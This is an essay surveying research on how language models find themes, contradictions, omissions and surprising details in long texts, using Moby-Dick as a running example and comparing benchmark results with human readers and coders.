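Writing teachers advise novelists to show rather than tell, so a novel about social class may describe many dinner tables but rarely use the word "class". Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell, Don't Show* that this is why ordinary *topic modelling* struggles with fiction. The standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same passages. Lucy and colleagues first had a small language model describe each passage in general terms, then ran LDA on the descriptions.

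They tested this on 11,600 passages that Goodreads users or the study guides SparkNotes and LitCharts had tagged with themes. Paid raters judged how closely each method's most prominent topic matched the tag shared by a set of passages. LDA on the original text found a "very related" topic for at most 27% of the sets, while the average on the descriptions was 60%. For passages that SparkNotes tags with gender, LDA on the original text produced "n't, got, say, man, know", while one set of descriptions produced "women, gender, expectations, roles, norms".

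Close paraphrases helped less (50%), presumably because they keep the surface detail. For example, one paraphrase of a passage from John Steinbeck's *The Pearl* only reworded a crushed bug as a squashed insect.

The small models did worse still when they had to name topics directly, with 28–48% of their labels very related. Many labels were too broad, and Llama 3.1 8B put a third of all passages under "life". In a preliminary test, the larger GPT-4o named topics about as well directly as through descriptions, so today's leading models probably don't need the description step.

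All the methods did best on war, religion and education, and worst on hypocrisy, ambition and innocence. War has soldiers and religion has churches, but hypocrisy and loyalty have no typical setting or objects.

A model's description of a passage can also omit the theme. In a second test, Lucy and colleagues looked for passages about race in books taught in American high schools. They compared the results with labels for 1,645 passages, which four students had spent four months producing. In one of the worst misses, the model's description left out a racist stereotype. But in a few apparent false alarms, the model had correctly identified a mention of race that the students missed.

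### Grouping takes more work than searching

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by how the number of small judgments they require grows with the length of the text. Searching N passages for a known theme takes N judgments. If the themes haven't been identified yet, each passage must be compared with an example from every group found so far, which can take up to N × M judgments for M groups. For a novel of 488 passages and 20 themes, that could mean 9,760 judgments, compared with 488 to search for one known theme.

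To test whether it matters in practice how fast a task's work grows with text length, researchers trained a small Qwen3.5 model separately on each of 22 tasks. On the 12 tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 as texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the ten where it grows faster, including sorting scientific abstracts by an unstated topic, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.51. A form of sparse attention that takes less computation, because it processes each document separately, barely lowered scores on the first kind of task but lowered them by 27% on the second, even at 2,000 tokens.

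A larger model would do better, but novels are much longer than 32,000 tokens. They are also harder to sort than the abstracts in the test, which each belong to one group. The musket scene, for example, could belong under loyalty, fear and duty.

### Counting over a long text

Calling loyalty "the main theme" of a novel is partly a claim about how often it appears. One decisive scene can matter more than twenty passing remarks, but a theme that hardly ever appears is unlikely to be the main one. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name that tests whether models can make such claims about frequency correctly.

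The synthetic half consists of long lists of short texts, such as phone messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model has to categorise each item, for example as spam or not spam, and then answer a question about the whole list. The question might be which category is most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. The second question has the same form as asking whether loyalty becomes more prominent late in a novel.

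The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays *Dungeons & Dragons*. Episodes average 55,000 tokens. The questions are about things like dice rolls and spells, which fans had counted by hand. A numerical answer gets partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer off by one scores 0.75 and one off by two scores 0.56.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 128,000 tokens | One episode | Three episodes |
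|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 25.1% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |

Some of the low scores come from missing answers. On synthetic texts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. For 64% of the questions at that length, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its limit on reasoning before giving an answer.

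When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category next to every item, four models improved by only 1 to 11 points, so recognising the items was not the main difficulty. A model could therefore recognise every scene about loyalty and still be wrong about how common such scenes are. An agent that used GPT-5, keyword search and code scored 16 to 18 points lower on the transcripts than GPT-5 did with the full text.

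Newer models have the same weakness. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 full documents of different lengths. Its score on OOLONG's synthetic questions fell from 71.8% at 10,000 tokens to 47.9% at 320,000. On RULER, which mostly tests finding information in a text, it scored 95.4% at both lengths. The OOLONG figures come from only 30 questions per length, but the gap between the two tests is too large to be due to chance.

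Dividing the work often helps. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program that starts many copies of itself, each examining some of the entries. This raised GPT-5's score from 59.2% to 81.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89.8% with the same method. Part of the gain is probably because the texts were as long as 4 million tokens, more than GPT-5 can take in at once. GPT-5 still did worse on questions about exact numbers, scoring 69.3%, compared with 87–89% on questions about categories, comparisons and users.

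The gain is even larger on a version that asks about pairs of entries, which is closer to linking scenes in a novel. According to *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 alone scored at most 0.1% on this version, but 58.0% when it could call itself on parts of the text.

A model that already counts well can lose accuracy when it splits a text and passes the parts to copies of itself. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the text directly and 60.0% when it used this recursive method. Splitting also suits a list of separate messages better than a novel, because a copy that receives only the musket scene from *Moby-Dick* may lack the context that explains Starbuck's anger at Ahab.

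These tests don't include the leading models of late 2026, which may count better. Still, a reader who wants to know how prominent a theme is should ask for a list of instances by chapter, check some of them, and count them with software.

### Supplying the critic's quotation

*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) tests the last step, citing evidence. It gives models a complete novel and a passage of published criticism with its quotation from the novel removed. The models must supply the missing quotation, of up to five sentences. The 292 examples cover seven novels, including *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and *The Scarlet Letter*.

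One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, attempted 40 of the examples. She could search the text and consult Wikipedia summaries. The table gives the share of correct quotations when the models also had to explain their choice.

| Reader or method | All 292 examples | The 40 examples the human tried |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 47.5% |
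| o3 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| Vector retrieval, first result only | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Human expert | – | 55.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 25 correct answers and the human expert gave 22. The model took about 45 seconds per example, and the expert took about 12 minutes. But a lead of three answers over one expert doesn't show that the model is better at this than literary scholars. The models' quotations were too long. On average, Gemini's were 3.0 times the length of the critic's, GPT-4.1's were 4.8 times, and the human expert's were 2.1 times. The scoring accepted partial matches, so a longer quotation had a better chance of including the right sentence.

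The vector retrieval result is striking because the critic had already put the idea into words, which is usually the hard part of searching for a theme. But counting only the top-ranked passage is a strict test, and a longer list would have contained more of the right passages.

In one example from *The Scarlet Letter*, a critic calls Chillingworth a stooping, melodramatic villain. The three best models wrongly chose a passage about his uneven shoulders, which matches the stoop. The critic had quoted a description of horror twisting across his face like a snake. The human expert considered both passages and picked the one about horror because it better fitted the word "melodrama".

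In other cases, the answer key was too narrow. For a passage about the trial in *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the human chose the same quotation about the public's anger at the accused, Justine, but the critic had quoted a line about Frankenstein's own gloomy thoughts. *RELIC* (2022), which introduced the collection of criticism behind this test, also found cases where several quotations fit the same claim.

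The test covers only part of theme-finding, because the critic has already noticed, grouped and named everything. CrossChapterQA's questions about recurring devices come closer to testing noticing and grouping.

### A theme from the text or from the critics

All seven novels are classics, so the models' training data may include both the books and the criticism. Thai and Iyyer tested GPT-4 without the novel's text to flag quotations it could produce from memory, but they did not automatically remove those examples. The scores may therefore include some answers recalled from training.

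Remembered themes can be good ones, since critics have studied these books at length. But a model that relies on them can't find themes in a new novel this way, and it will miss whatever the critics missed. It may also attribute to a passage something that isn't in it. In one description that Lucy and colleagues examined, the model contrasted the dialogue with a character's Iranian background, a correct detail that the passage didn't mention.

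As with summaries, asking the same question with and without the text can help separate what a model reads from what it already knows. *SAGE* (2026) similarly distinguishes between judging a story by its text and judging it by its title and reputation. For OOLONG, Bertsch and colleagues gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts. The best run got 6 of 100 questions right, and those looked like lucky guesses.

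For *Moby-Dick*, a reader could ask a model for the main themes twice, first with only the title and then with the full text. A theme that appears only the second time, with quotations to support it, is more likely to come from the text than from the model's training data. A theme that appears both times could come from either.

### Comparing models with human coders

Interview transcripts avoid much of this problem because they are usually unpublished. Social scientists analyse them by labelling segments of text with short *codes* and grouping the codes into themes. They often define each code in a *codebook* so that two people can work independently and compare results.

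The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person finds a theme in 4 of 100 segments and a model finds it in 5, but only one segment is tagged by both. They agree on 93 segments, including 92 that neither tagged. If they tagged at random at the same rates, they would agree on about 91, so kappa is only 0.19.

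*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same figures for one theme in mathematics-education transcripts, with 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.20. A third measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.97. The paper recommends reading such measures together because kappa can be low when a category is rare. The low kappa is still a useful warning for someone looking for a rare theme. In the example above, the model missed three of the four segments that the person found.

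*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) calls a kappa of 0.60–0.80 substantial and anything higher excellent. Two people with a finished codebook reached 0.84 on 20 interviews in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025). Models have usually scored lower:

- **Three themes in 204 segments.** In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o exceeded 0.6 on each theme after researchers tuned the settings and prompts. The best result, 0.7, was for the theme with the clearest criteria.
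- **Thirty-six themes in 120 segments.** In *Credibility Matters* (2026), two people reached 0.78 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with model-assisted coding was 0.55 and 0.59. The model's official role was only to suggest labels beforehand, so this is weak evidence about how well it codes.
- **Several models with one codebook.** *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports 0.738 across all coders, human and machine. GPT 5.2 agreed best with the researchers, and Gemini 3 agreed least with the other coders.

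The last figure does not cover dividing the interviews into excerpts, which the models did less well. People and models each did this separately, and the researchers kept the human excerpts because they picked out the relevant passages better. The models were therefore coding passages that people had already selected.

Models also tend to miss distinctions between themes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the model attached more codes to each segment than a human coder did (2.33 against 1.85), but it used fewer different codes overall. It then combined them into fewer, much larger themes. The 2026 study compared the model with only one person's analysis, but its result resembles that of Llama 3.1 8B, which put a third of all passages under "life".

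Kappa is less useful when each coder invents their own themes, because it counts only exact matches. If a person writes "betrayal" and a model writes "broken trust", kappa counts this as a disagreement.

### Testing for more than a plausible answer

Competent readers disagree about themes, so a fixed answer key will reject some good answers. Without a key, a vague answer such as "the struggle between good and evil" is hard to mark wrong, and an LLM judge may reward its breadth. The same risk affects GraphRAG's scores for comprehensiveness and diversity.

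For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) had specialists in literature and linguistics write 236 open questions with ideal answers, then used human and LLM judges to grade 17 models. Even the strongest struggled with ambiguity, literary style and questions based on false assumptions.

Another approach tests whether a theme is specific. Lucy and colleagues showed two experienced annotators a passage with the three top topics a method had assigned to it and an "intruder" that the method had classed as irrelevant. The annotators rated each topic's relevance from 1 to 3. When Llama 3.1 8B assigned topics directly, the first topic averaged 2.64 and the intruder averaged 1.40. The same test could work for whole books. Readers of *Moby-Dick* would see the themes a model found in it, along with one it found in another sea novel. If they couldn't pick out the intruder, the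 themes would be too general.

A claim about a theme is easier to check when the model has to quote the book. Software can confirm that each quotation is in the book, a check that Thai and Iyyer ran, and a reader can then judge whether the quotation supports the theme. The quotations should come from the beginning, middle and end, since three about loyalty from a single chapter would show only that loyalty matters in that chapter.

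The model should also look for counter-examples. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) points out that a later scene may challenge an interpretation that seemed right. It also recommends checking an unexpected interpretation against the text, which is fairer than rejecting it because it isn't in the answer key. In *Moby-Dick*, Starbuck may put the musket back out of loyalty to Ahab or out of horror at the idea of murder. A good answer about loyalty would quote the scene and identify which reading the surrounding text supports.

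## Surfacing contradictions, outliers and other surprising findings

Finding what is surprising in *Moby-Dick* is harder than finding passages about loyalty, because the reader has no word to search for. Vector retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so asking it what is surprising in the book would probably return scenes in which a character is surprised.

Rewording the question doesn't help, because only someone who already suspects the surprising finding would ask a question specific enough to retrieve the right passages. For example, "Does Bulkington appear again after chapter 23?" is easy to check, but only someone who suspects that he disappears would ask it. An agent that searches repeatedly has the same problem, unless it comes across something odd while looking for something else.

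Better embeddings wouldn't solve the problem of finding surprising passages, because embeddings represent what a passage means, and surprise depends on what the reader expects. Those expectations come from the rest of the book or from outside it. A page on whale anatomy may surprise one reader but not a marine biologist. To find a surprise, a system has to compare a passage with other parts of the book or with outside knowledge, depending on the kind of surprise.

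| Kind of surprise | Example from *Moby-Dick* | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The *Pequod* has a tiller made from a whale's jawbone in chapter 16, but its helm has spokes, like a wheel, in chapter 61 | One passage with another |
| Outlier | Chapter 122 is only a few lines long | One passage with all the others |
| Omission | Bulkington vanishes after chapter 23 | The text with what it led the reader to expect |
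| Departure from common belief | Ishmael decides in chapter 32 that a whale is a fish | A passage with knowledge from outside the book |

Melville never says that a tiller has no spokes, so a model has to know this already to notice the contradiction. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests models on plot holes, likewise says that finding what it calls continuity errors takes common sense and knowledge of the world as well as comparing explicit statements. The other kinds of plot hole it lists are characters acting out of character, factual errors, impossible events and unresolved storylines.

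### Unusual words and unusual ideas

Language models do provide a numerical measure of surprise. The *surprisal* of a token is

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | the text before it)

where P is the probability that the model gave the token before seeing it. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Perplexity*, a related measure, is 2 to the power of the average surprisal.

Both measures have some connection with new ideas. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports that award-winning papers had higher perplexity than other papers. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (2024) calculated surprisal using a version of GPT-2 trained only on Wikipedia, and found that papers experts considered novel had a higher average than ordinary ones.

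However, eight papers in the 2024 study had high surprisal, but the experts didn't consider them novel. Two were full of mathematical notation, one addressed the reader as "you", and three came from a single team whose writing style seems to have raised the scores. In *Moby-Dick*, the same measure would probably pick out the sailors' dialect, but it couldn't detect Bulkington's absence because it only scores tokens that appear in the text.

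### From 100 claims to 4.5 million pairs

Some surprises also take far more work to find than others. Singhal and colleagues classify tasks by how the number of small judgments grows with the length of the text, and call this growth *corpus task complexity*. Proving that a method is the best possible can be difficult, so in practice they base the classification on the best method they can identify for each task.

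To find the claim that contradicts a given one, a model has to compare the given claim with each of the others, so the number of checks grows linearly with the number of claims. To find all the contradictions, it may have to compare every pair of claims, which takes N(N − 1)/2 checks for N claims. That is 4,950 checks for 100 claims and 4,498,500 for 3,000 claims, so 30 times as many claims need about 900 times as many checks.

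| Task | Checks needed | 100 claims | 3,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a claim that contradicts a given one | about N | 100 | 3,000 |
| Find the rarest of 20 topics | up to 20 × N | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Find all contradictory pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 4,498,500 |
| Find all contradictory groups of three | N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 | 161,700 | about 4.5 billion |

The last row can matter in a detective novel. One chapter might mention that a train left at nine, another that the journey takes three hours, and a third that a passenger on that train arrived at ten. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

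Outliers fall in between, because finding them resembles grouping scenes by theme, where each passage is compared once with each topic. The work grows in proportion to the text if the number of topics stays the same, and faster if longer texts bring new topics.

### Twenty-two tasks and a small model

Singhal and colleagues' benchmark, CTC-BENCH, has 22 tasks. In ten of them, the work grows faster than the text. In one of these ten, three contradictory pairs are hidden among sentences from medical abstracts. For example, one sentence reports that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer, and another says that it is associated with a higher risk. A text of 2,000 tokens contains 56 sentences, or 1,540 possible pairs, while a text of 32,000 tokens contains 762 sentences, or 289,941 possible pairs.

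The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on each task. They tested *block-sparse* attention, which uses less compute and lets only the question and answer draw on more than one document.

| Result | Linear tasks | Tasks with faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at 2,000 tokens | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| Average score at 32,000 tokens | 0.788 | 0.511 |
| Loss from block-sparse attention at 2,000 tokens | negligible | 26.9% |
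| Loss from block-sparse attention at 32,000 tokens | negligible | 65.9% |
| Share of the 32,000-token score kept at 128,000 tokens | 28–100% | 4–14% |

The last row comes from a subset of ten tasks, and the models had trained only on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

Block-sparse attention does well on linear tasks because the model can match the question with each document in turn. It is less suited to finding contradictions, because the question doesn't include either claim and the model has processed each claim without access to the other. With full attention, the model can draw on every earlier claim as it processes a new one. Singhal and colleagues argue that this makes long-context models especially suitable for finding contradictions, although full attention takes too much computation for very large collections.

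They found a similar pattern when they compared two versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The hybrid version, which replaces some full-attention layers with ones that need less compute, did about as well as the other version on linear tasks but worse on the rest. The Qwen model is also a hybrid, with full attention in only a quarter of its layers, so a model with full attention throughout might have declined less as the texts got longer.

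### From medical claims to a novel

These results don't show that a leading model would fail to find the contradictions in a novel. The tests used small models, and in the Qwen family the smallest ones lost the most from block-sparse attention, so larger models may lose less. Many current models also use kinds of sparse attention that let tokens draw on selected tokens from other parts of the text, which may do less harm than block-sparse attention did.

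The count of pairs is also a worst case, because it treats the text as an unordered set of claims. Most pairs of sentences in *Moby-Dick* are unrelated and don't need to be compared, such as one about Queequeg's birthplace and one about what the tiller is made of.

In other ways, a novel is harder than the test. *Moby-Dick* is almost nine times as long as the longest texts used to train the models. Its sentences depend on context, while the researchers chose medical claims that make sense alone. Each model was also trained for its task, usually on 20,000 examples. A language model wrote one sentence in each contradictory pair, and Singhal and colleagues think subtle signs of this probably made the pairs easier to find than real contradictions.

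Larger models also struggle when a task involves more than finding facts. In *LEAPS* (2026), leading commercial models did very well on recall tasks, but with 512,000 tokens of text they were often no better than naive baselines on three tasks that involved learning patterns or tracking changes. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Neither study tested the models on finding contradictions in a novel.

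Older models were poor at finding contradictions within a single document. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) reports accuracies from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and prompt, and higher accuracies for contradictions between two documents. Most models were also better at detecting contradictions between important statements. This is a problem for finding surprises, because a detail such as the spokes on the *Pequod*'s helm is unimportant until someone notices it is wrong. These results are too old to show how well current models would do.

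### Noticing what is missing

An omission leaves nothing in the text to find. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and *pull requests* (proposed changes to computer code). They gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

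| Model (tested in 2025) | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into poems instead of removing them, three models found nearly all of the extra lines. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average for omissions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism causes this difference, because it matches queries with the keys of tokens, and a missing line has no key. Marking each gap with a placeholder such as "missing line" raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But readers can add placeholders only if they already know where the gaps are.

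The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find a single omission in a novel. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per text.

Newer results are better but mixed. In June 2026, AbsenceBench's official leaderboard still had the same top four models and scores as the original paper, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), an AI agent reran the test with Claude Sonnet 4, using the original prompts. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on pull requests, averaging 81.1. It found 99.9% of the missing lines in the pull requests, but more than 70% of the lines it listed weren't missing. An earlier run went badly because the model stopped following its instructions, so the agent repeated the work in smaller batches with automatic checks.

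Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave the same kind of task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using contracts, pull requests and long sets of maths problems. They describe performance as still far from the maximum. Insertions were again easier to detect than omissions. Stray spaces inside words, which are common in scanned books, made omissions even harder to find. The effect was strongest when a moderate share of words were broken up this way.

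In all of these tests, the model has the complete original. Singhal and colleagues classify the task as linear because the lines of both versions are in the same order, so a model can compare them line by line. When they shuffle the passages, the work grows with the square of the length. With a novel, the model has no complete version to compare it with, so it has to work out what should be there.

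### Replacing an absence with a list of checks

A study of medical notes comes closer to this situation. An AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, and an LLM judge can then check the notes against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was accurate, and the other had a fact removed, added or altered.

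The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the accurate version, where chance would be 50%. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79–94% of the time when facts were added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when facts were omitted. Rewording the prompt or having judges vote didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check.

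Listing the facts in the transcript, then checking whether each one was in the note, helped a model find omissions. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of accurate ones. Another version that did everything in a single call caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the omissions and failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere.

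The same approach could find Bulkington. A model could list every character whom the narrator introduces with some care, then search for each one's last appearance. This takes only one search per character, and each search has a name to look for. But the model would have to decide in advance that characters are worth listing, and it would need separate lists for objects, promises or unanswered questions.

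### Listing every claim first

A similar reply applies to contradictions. A model could list all the claims in a book and then compare them in batches, instead of searching the full text for contradictions. Listing the claims can work well on short texts. Fox and colleagues' procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for a set of invented consultations. A novel is much longer, and a list made before anyone knows what matters may leave out the spokes.

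The cost depends on how the model compares the claims. Suppose it has listed 3,000 claims of 30 tokens each. The software could put them all in a single prompt, or divide them into 30 groups of 100 and give the model two groups at a time. Comparing every pair of groups would take 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 calls. The table uses GPT 5.6 Sol's price of $4 per million input tokens and leaves out the cost of instructions and answers.

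| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims at once | 1 | 90,000 | $0.36 |
| Two groups of 100 at a time | 435 | 2.6 million | $10 |
| One pair at a time | 4,498,500 | 270 million | $1,080 |

Batches are affordable, but each one still contains 19,900 pairs, so the model can overlook a contradiction there too. Checking one pair at a time avoids this but can produce many false alarms. If the book had ten real contradictions and the model wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 consistent pairs, it would raise about 450 false alarms, and a reader would have to check about 46 flagged pairs for each real contradiction.

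Checking fewer pairs costs less and produces fewer false alarms. Vector retrieval can narrow down the pairs by using each claim as a search query. Comparing every claim with the ten most similar ones takes at most 30,000 checks instead of 4.5 million. The two claims about smoking would almost certainly be compared, since they share most of their words. The claims about the tiller and the spokes might not be, although grouping claims by subject, such as the ship's equipment, could bring them together.

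*LegalWiz* (2025) uses such a sequence to find contradictions in artificial legal documents. A fast filter picks likely pairs, and a small model classifies them. A large language model then examines the pairs that the small model labels contradictory or classifies with low confidence, and people check the results. Such a system can miss any contradiction that the first filter drops.

*Recursive Language Models* provides the best evidence for dividing up the work. Calling a model on parts of the text raised GPT-5's score on questions about pairs of entries from almost zero to 58.0%. GPT-5 scored 43.9% when it wrote code without such calls, and 76.0% when the calls could start further calls. The average question cost 16 cents with the full text, 69 cents with code alone and 33 to 39 cents with calls.

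The search for contradictions is harder to divide up this way, because judging whether two claims contradict each other usually requires reading them together. In that test, whether a pair counts depends on the category of each entry, so a model can label the entries one by one and leave the pairing to ordinary code. The test also had only 20 questions.

### Findings that a summary smooths over

Even if a model detects something surprising, it may leave it out of its output. Fox and colleagues compared 53 medical notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and counted 1,030 discrepancies. More than half were missing facts. Another common type was lost uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. In three published audits of AI scribes, omissions also made up most of the errors (54–86%).

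There is less direct evidence about books. Summaries of novels often leave out important events, and Liu and Liu found that notes taken piece by piece on company reports omitted the one risk that should have changed the conclusion. Surprising details seem especially likely to be left out, because they are usually small and don't fit the main story. A reader looking for them should therefore have the model work from the original text rather than a summary.

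A model can also recognise that something is new and then describe it as familiar. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading models whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and the models could search only earlier papers. Each model gave an ordinary answer to each question and, in a separate session, a plain yes or no.

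GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to choose, but said so clearly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it typically acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier work had answered most of it. The gap between the two figures was at least 30 percentage points for all six models. When a question had been studied and the models had the relevant paper, they said so plainly in 88–100% of their answers.

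Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. Closely related papers seem to cause the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The models also exaggerated how much earlier papers had covered. Of their 43 claims that a paper nearly answered one of the new questions, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those when they checked the papers separately.

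Something similar could happen with a novel that resembles well-known ones. A model might detect that a character disappears but describe this as a common device in sea stories. Asking for its verdict first would probably not be enough. In a test where all the models had the same papers, doing so raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still played down what was new. Building the answer from a separate verdict and separate checks of the papers raised the share to 92%. For a book, this would mean supplying the relevant passages in a new session and asking whether each suspected oddity is real.

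### Do models and experts find the same things surprising?

A direct test would compare the findings that experts and a model each mark as most surprising in a long report. In the nearest published tests, models rate whole papers instead. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model graded 276 finance and accounting papers. Its scores for correctness and clarity helped predict which papers reached a top-three journal, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Only 18 papers reached those journals, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and journals also reject important work.

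Zyskind had more success by averaging written ratings from several models and using examples graded by reviewers to convert the average into a novelty grade. This method predicted reviewers' grades about as well as an earlier one that needs access to a model's internal workings. The ratings therefore contain some information about novelty, even if a single score is a poor guide.

Experts are an unreliable standard too. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that ratings of published papers depended more on the judge than on the paper. The 2025 perplexity study also found that reviewers disagree more about papers with high perplexity. A model that disagrees with one expert about which findings are surprising might therefore agree with another. A fairer test would use several experts and first measure how often they agree.

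## Guiding a reader through a long text

What is surprising in a novel depends on how far the reader has got. A reader who has just finished chapter 23 of *Moby-Dick* has no reason yet to wonder where Bulkington has gone, and a tool that told them he disappears from the story would give something away. A system can answer a question using only the question and the text, but to guide a reader it also has to track where they are and what they know, withhold what comes later, choose what to show them next, and point them back to the page.

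| Part of guiding | Example for a reader at the end of chapter 36 | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Remind them who Bulkington is, but not Ahab | Everything up to the bookmark, and the conversation so far |
| Withholding | Explain why Starbuck objects to the hunt without mentioning the musket | A filter on position, or a model that follows instructions |
| Choosing what to show next | Suggest keeping Starbuck's objection in mind | The whole text |
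| Pointing back | Find the page where Ishmael meets Queequeg | A search of the pages already read |

A retriever can do well at reminding a reader of earlier events, because this usually takes only a few passages. It can also withhold later chapters, because the position of each chunk is recorded and the software can leave out everything past the bookmark. But choosing what a first-time reader should remember for later requires knowledge of the whole text, including the part that the guide mustn't reveal. In Moby-Dick, for example, only someone who knows about the musket in chapter 123 would tell the reader to remember what Starbuck said in chapter 36.

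*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a study of detective stories, offers a way to make this exact. It describes what a reader believes at paragraph i as

M(X, i) = p(· | X₁ … X_i)

Here X is the story, and p is the probability the reader assigns to each suspect being the culprit, based only on the first i paragraphs. After 200 paragraphs, a reader might give the gardener 50%, the doctor 30% and the niece 20%. A spoiler is anything that uses later paragraphs to shift those probabilities. "Keep an eye on the doctor" counts if the last chapter prompted it, even though it reveals no event. The advice to remember Starbuck's objection also counts, so a guide can hardly choose what to show next without giving away a little of what comes later. The formula also assumes a reader who takes in every paragraph, while real readers skim and forget.

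### A ticking suitcase

Steven Johnson has written fourteen books and works on NotebookLM at Google, so his account of using a long-context model to guide readers is partly about his employer's product. Johnson (2024) writes in *You Exist In The Long Context* that he got access in early 2024 to a version of Gemini with a million-token window, and that one of his first tests was to upload the whole of *The Infernal Machine*, his then-unpublished history book.

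He asked for four places where he alludes to a future event but withholds information to create suspense, with quotations, chapters, and an explanation of the technique and the event. Vector retrieval would have little text to match, because writers rarely mention that they are withholding something.

Gemini's first example came from the preface, which describes a cheap suitcase in the basement of New York's police headquarters and the faint sound of a ticking clock. The model quoted the passage, noted that Johnson doesn't reveal what is in the suitcase, and linked it to the bombing of the headquarters, which comes about two hundred pages later. Johnson considers this very close to human understanding, though without any inner life.

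The manuscript was unpublished, so the model couldn't answer from reviews or summaries. Its training data may still have covered some of the historical events, which is partly why Johnson asked about his narrative techniques.

But the suitcase is a weaker example than it looks. The passage introduces it as part of a clash between anarchists and the police, so most people who had read only the preface would expect a bomb. The answer Johnson prints gives no detail from the later chapter, such as who planted the bomb or when. A model given only the preface might have written the same answer, and asking it the same question would have tested this.

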